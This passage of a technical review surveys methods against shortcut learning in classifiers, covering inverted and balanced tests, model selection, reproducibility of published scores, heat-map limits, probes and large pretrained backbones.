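| MINE | 98 / 48 | 85 / 52 | 97 / 53 |

ERM failed on X-rays in the inverted test but not in the balanced one. It scored 79% on both the original and the balanced images and 46% on the inverted ones, slightly worse than ranking patients at random.

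Rebalancing alone nearly matched the best methods on X-rays, so adjustment methods should also be tested against it. But the patient's sex could still be partly recovered from the rebalanced model's features. MINE removed the confounder most completely but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

The gains also depended on the strength of the training correlation. On digits, no method helped much until about 85% of training examples had the usual pairing. At 95%, most methods gained 5 to 10 points over ERM on the inverted test, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. A method tested at only one strength could therefore look useless or excellent, depending on the strength chosen.

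Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, warn that random augmentation can hide subtle signs of disease. They instead train a teacher network on a small, carefully balanced set, then use its predictions at several layers to guide a student trained on the biased data. They report consistent improvements over ERM, augmentation and group-based methods. Like DFR, their method requires some data without the shortcut.

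Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, extend the tests to regression. When background colour predicted a digit's rotation in training, errors grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the usual range for that colour. In a classification task with the same pairing, failures were nearly all-or-nothing. Regression targets are continuous and don't form natural groups, so the researchers divide them into bins and balance the test data across targets and attributes.

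### No independent test of the adjustment methods

No independent benchmark appears to include front-door adjustment or confounder dictionaries. Neither is among the nine methods in the first release of DomainBed, the 20 in *Change is Hard*, or those that Müller and Berens tested. The broad comparison in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) says it covers methods ranging from those based on an auxiliary biased model to those that disentangle representations.

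The closest substitutes are the versions of rival methods that Gendron et al. and Hong et al. built for their own comparisons. Nguyen et al. list CICF in their main table, but they probably copied its averages from the CICF paper, since the two sets are the same.

This gap means that almost all the favourable results come from the methods' designers, who chose the baselines, settings and datasets. It is not evidence for or against the methods themselves. DomainBed's code is open to new algorithms, so a common test should be feasible, at least for the image classifiers.

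### Choosing the model and repeating the result

Researchers usually train many versions of a network and keep the one that does best on validation images. If those images contain the shortcut, this selection favours versions that rely on it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often did badly on the test domain, and attributes this to the spurious correlation in the validation set.

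Choosing settings on target images avoids this but uses information that a real user wouldn't have. The effect can be larger than the gains that papers report. On coloured MNIST in DomainBed, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on the training domains. When they chose the settings on the test domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%, so invariant risk minimisation outperformed ERM only with access to the target data.

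Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers should disclose when they have used the test domain to choose them. When they did this themselves, they allowed each method only 20 queries of the test domain and no early stopping. Mao and colleagues' ImageNet results would also count as selection on the test domain, because they selected models on the same images they used for their reported results.

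When shortcut labels are unavailable, one compromise is to stop training when accuracy on the worst class is highest, which requires only ordinary class labels. *Change is Hard* compared this rule with others on six datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was only 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping choice on average. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15 points below the best possible choice, and 31 points below it on one set of chest X-rays.

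Published scores can also be hard to reproduce. Nguyen and colleagues reran two rival methods, FACT and CIRL, ten times with the official code and kept the best result:

| Dataset | FACT, published | FACT, rerun | CIRL, published | CIRL, rerun | FAGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.6 | 84.3 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| Office-Home | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Digits-DG | 81.6 | 77.6 | 82.5 | 78.1 | 81.3 |

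On Digits-DG, FAGT is behind both published scores but more than 3 points ahead of both reruns. The ranking also reverses on Office-Home, so on two of the three datasets, which method wins depends on whether the comparison uses published or rerun scores.

Neither column is clearly correct. The FACT code came without configuration files for Office-Home and Digits-DG, so Nguyen and colleagues used the settings described in the FACT paper and may have missed something. They also had more reason to tune their own method than the methods they compared it with, although keeping the best of ten reruns favours those other methods.

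The ERM baseline's four scores on Digits-DG are identical to those of an earlier baseline in the same table, which suggests that they were also copied. If FACT and CIRL lost about 4 points in the new setting, ERM's score might also have changed, which would change FAGT's 7.6-point lead over it.

### Heat maps and stronger tests

Papers on adjustment often show heat maps in which the new network attends to the object and the old one to the background. These maps and the increase in CaaM's attention to the object suggest that a shortcut has gone, but for several reasons neither is proof.

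An attention weight alone doesn't determine how much a region affects the prediction. Suppose the object gets 78% of the attention and adds 1 to the logit per unit of weight, while the background gets 22% and subtracts 5 per unit. The object then contributes 0.78 and the background −1.1, so their combined contribution is negative even though the object gets most of the attention.

In a deep layer, the features at each position can also encode its surroundings, so a map centred on the bird doesn't rule out that the network used the lake next to it. And many shortcuts aren't spatially separate from the object. In coloured MNIST with coloured digits, the map would fall on the digit whether the network used its shape or its colour. The filter in the retinal scans affected the whole image.

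More direct tests change the shortcut and check whether the prediction changes, for example by pasting the same bird onto different backgrounds and counting how often the answer changes. The replacement has to be chosen carefully, because a blank is not always neutral. Kirichenko and colleagues noted that in the two-part images described above, a black top half may look more like a 1 than a 0, since a 1 has fewer white pixels.

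The game-theory study by Li and colleagues turns this idea into a score using pairs of images. Some pairs differ in colour but have the same label, and others share a colour but have different labels. For each set, the score compares how often the predictions agree with how often the labels agree:

S = P(same prediction) − P(same label).

If a classifier follows colour alone, its predictions never agree on the first set, where the labels always agree, so S = −1. On the second set, its predictions always agree and the labels never do, so S = 1. The shortcut bias is the second score minus the first, divided by two. It is 1 for this classifier and 0 for one that follows the digit.

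Varying the correlation between background and label in the test data shows how much a classifier's accuracy depends on the shortcut. Suppose a classifier gets 96% right when the background matches the label and 60% when it doesn't. If a share p of the test images match, its accuracy is 60 + 36p per cent. That is 94% when 95% of the images match, as in training, 78% when half match, so that there is no correlation, and 62% when only 5% match. A classifier that ignored the background would have the same accuracy at every p, and an adjustment method that works should at least make accuracy vary less with p.

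Probes test whether the features still contain the shortcut. If a sufficiently flexible probe performs at chance, that is strong evidence that the last layer can't use the shortcut. A successful probe is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on it. DFR, for example, keeps the old features, including the background ones, and only changes their weights. Rebalancing also did well on the inverted X-rays, although a probe could still partly recover the patient's sex from the features. The strongest evidence would therefore combine a probe with a test that changes the shortcut.

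Removing one shortcut may also leave others that the model may use instead. Müller and Berens cite a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all positive cases came from a single source. Models could recognise that source from laterality markers, annotations or image borders.

### What large pretrained backbones change

Many adjustment methods were first tested on small networks pretrained on ImageNet. Larger backbones raise the baseline, but not uniformly. In *Change is Hard*, worst-group accuracy rose consistently as the pretraining data grew from standard ImageNet to a larger version and then to the still larger SWAG collection. Results for vision transformers and ResNets were mixed, so the data seems to have mattered more than the architecture.

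For text, *UNMASK* compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has more extensive pretraining. With ERM, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 9.2 points higher than BERT's at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but 3.3 points lower at detecting toxic comments. RoBERTa may have learned more associations between demographic terms and toxicity from its stronger pretraining.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tests CLIP, a large model that learned from images and captions and can classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. The test, UrbanCars, has two types of vehicle and two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. Without correction, CLIP got 50% right overall, no better than guessing, and 0% on the worst combination of vehicle and shortcuts. A new debiasing method on the same frozen network reached 90% overall and 81% on that combination,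 so the network's features already contained most of the information the task needed.

Freezing the backbone also reduces the compute needed for the simplest comparisons. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) keeps two medical foundation models fixed and trains only a two-layer classifier on top, which is enough to run DFR. It tests each model on data where the shortcut always agrees with the label and on data where it never does. The same setup would work for comparing a dictionary or attention module with a control, a plain trainable layer of equal size.

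Style benchmarks are less informative when the backbone was pretrained on web images. The pretraining data probably included many sketches and cartoons, so leaving sketches out of the PACS training set no longer makes them a new style for the model. Tests that reverse a pairing between object and background, such as birds and lakes, remain more informative, because having both in the pretraining data doesn't determine how much weight a classifier gives to each.
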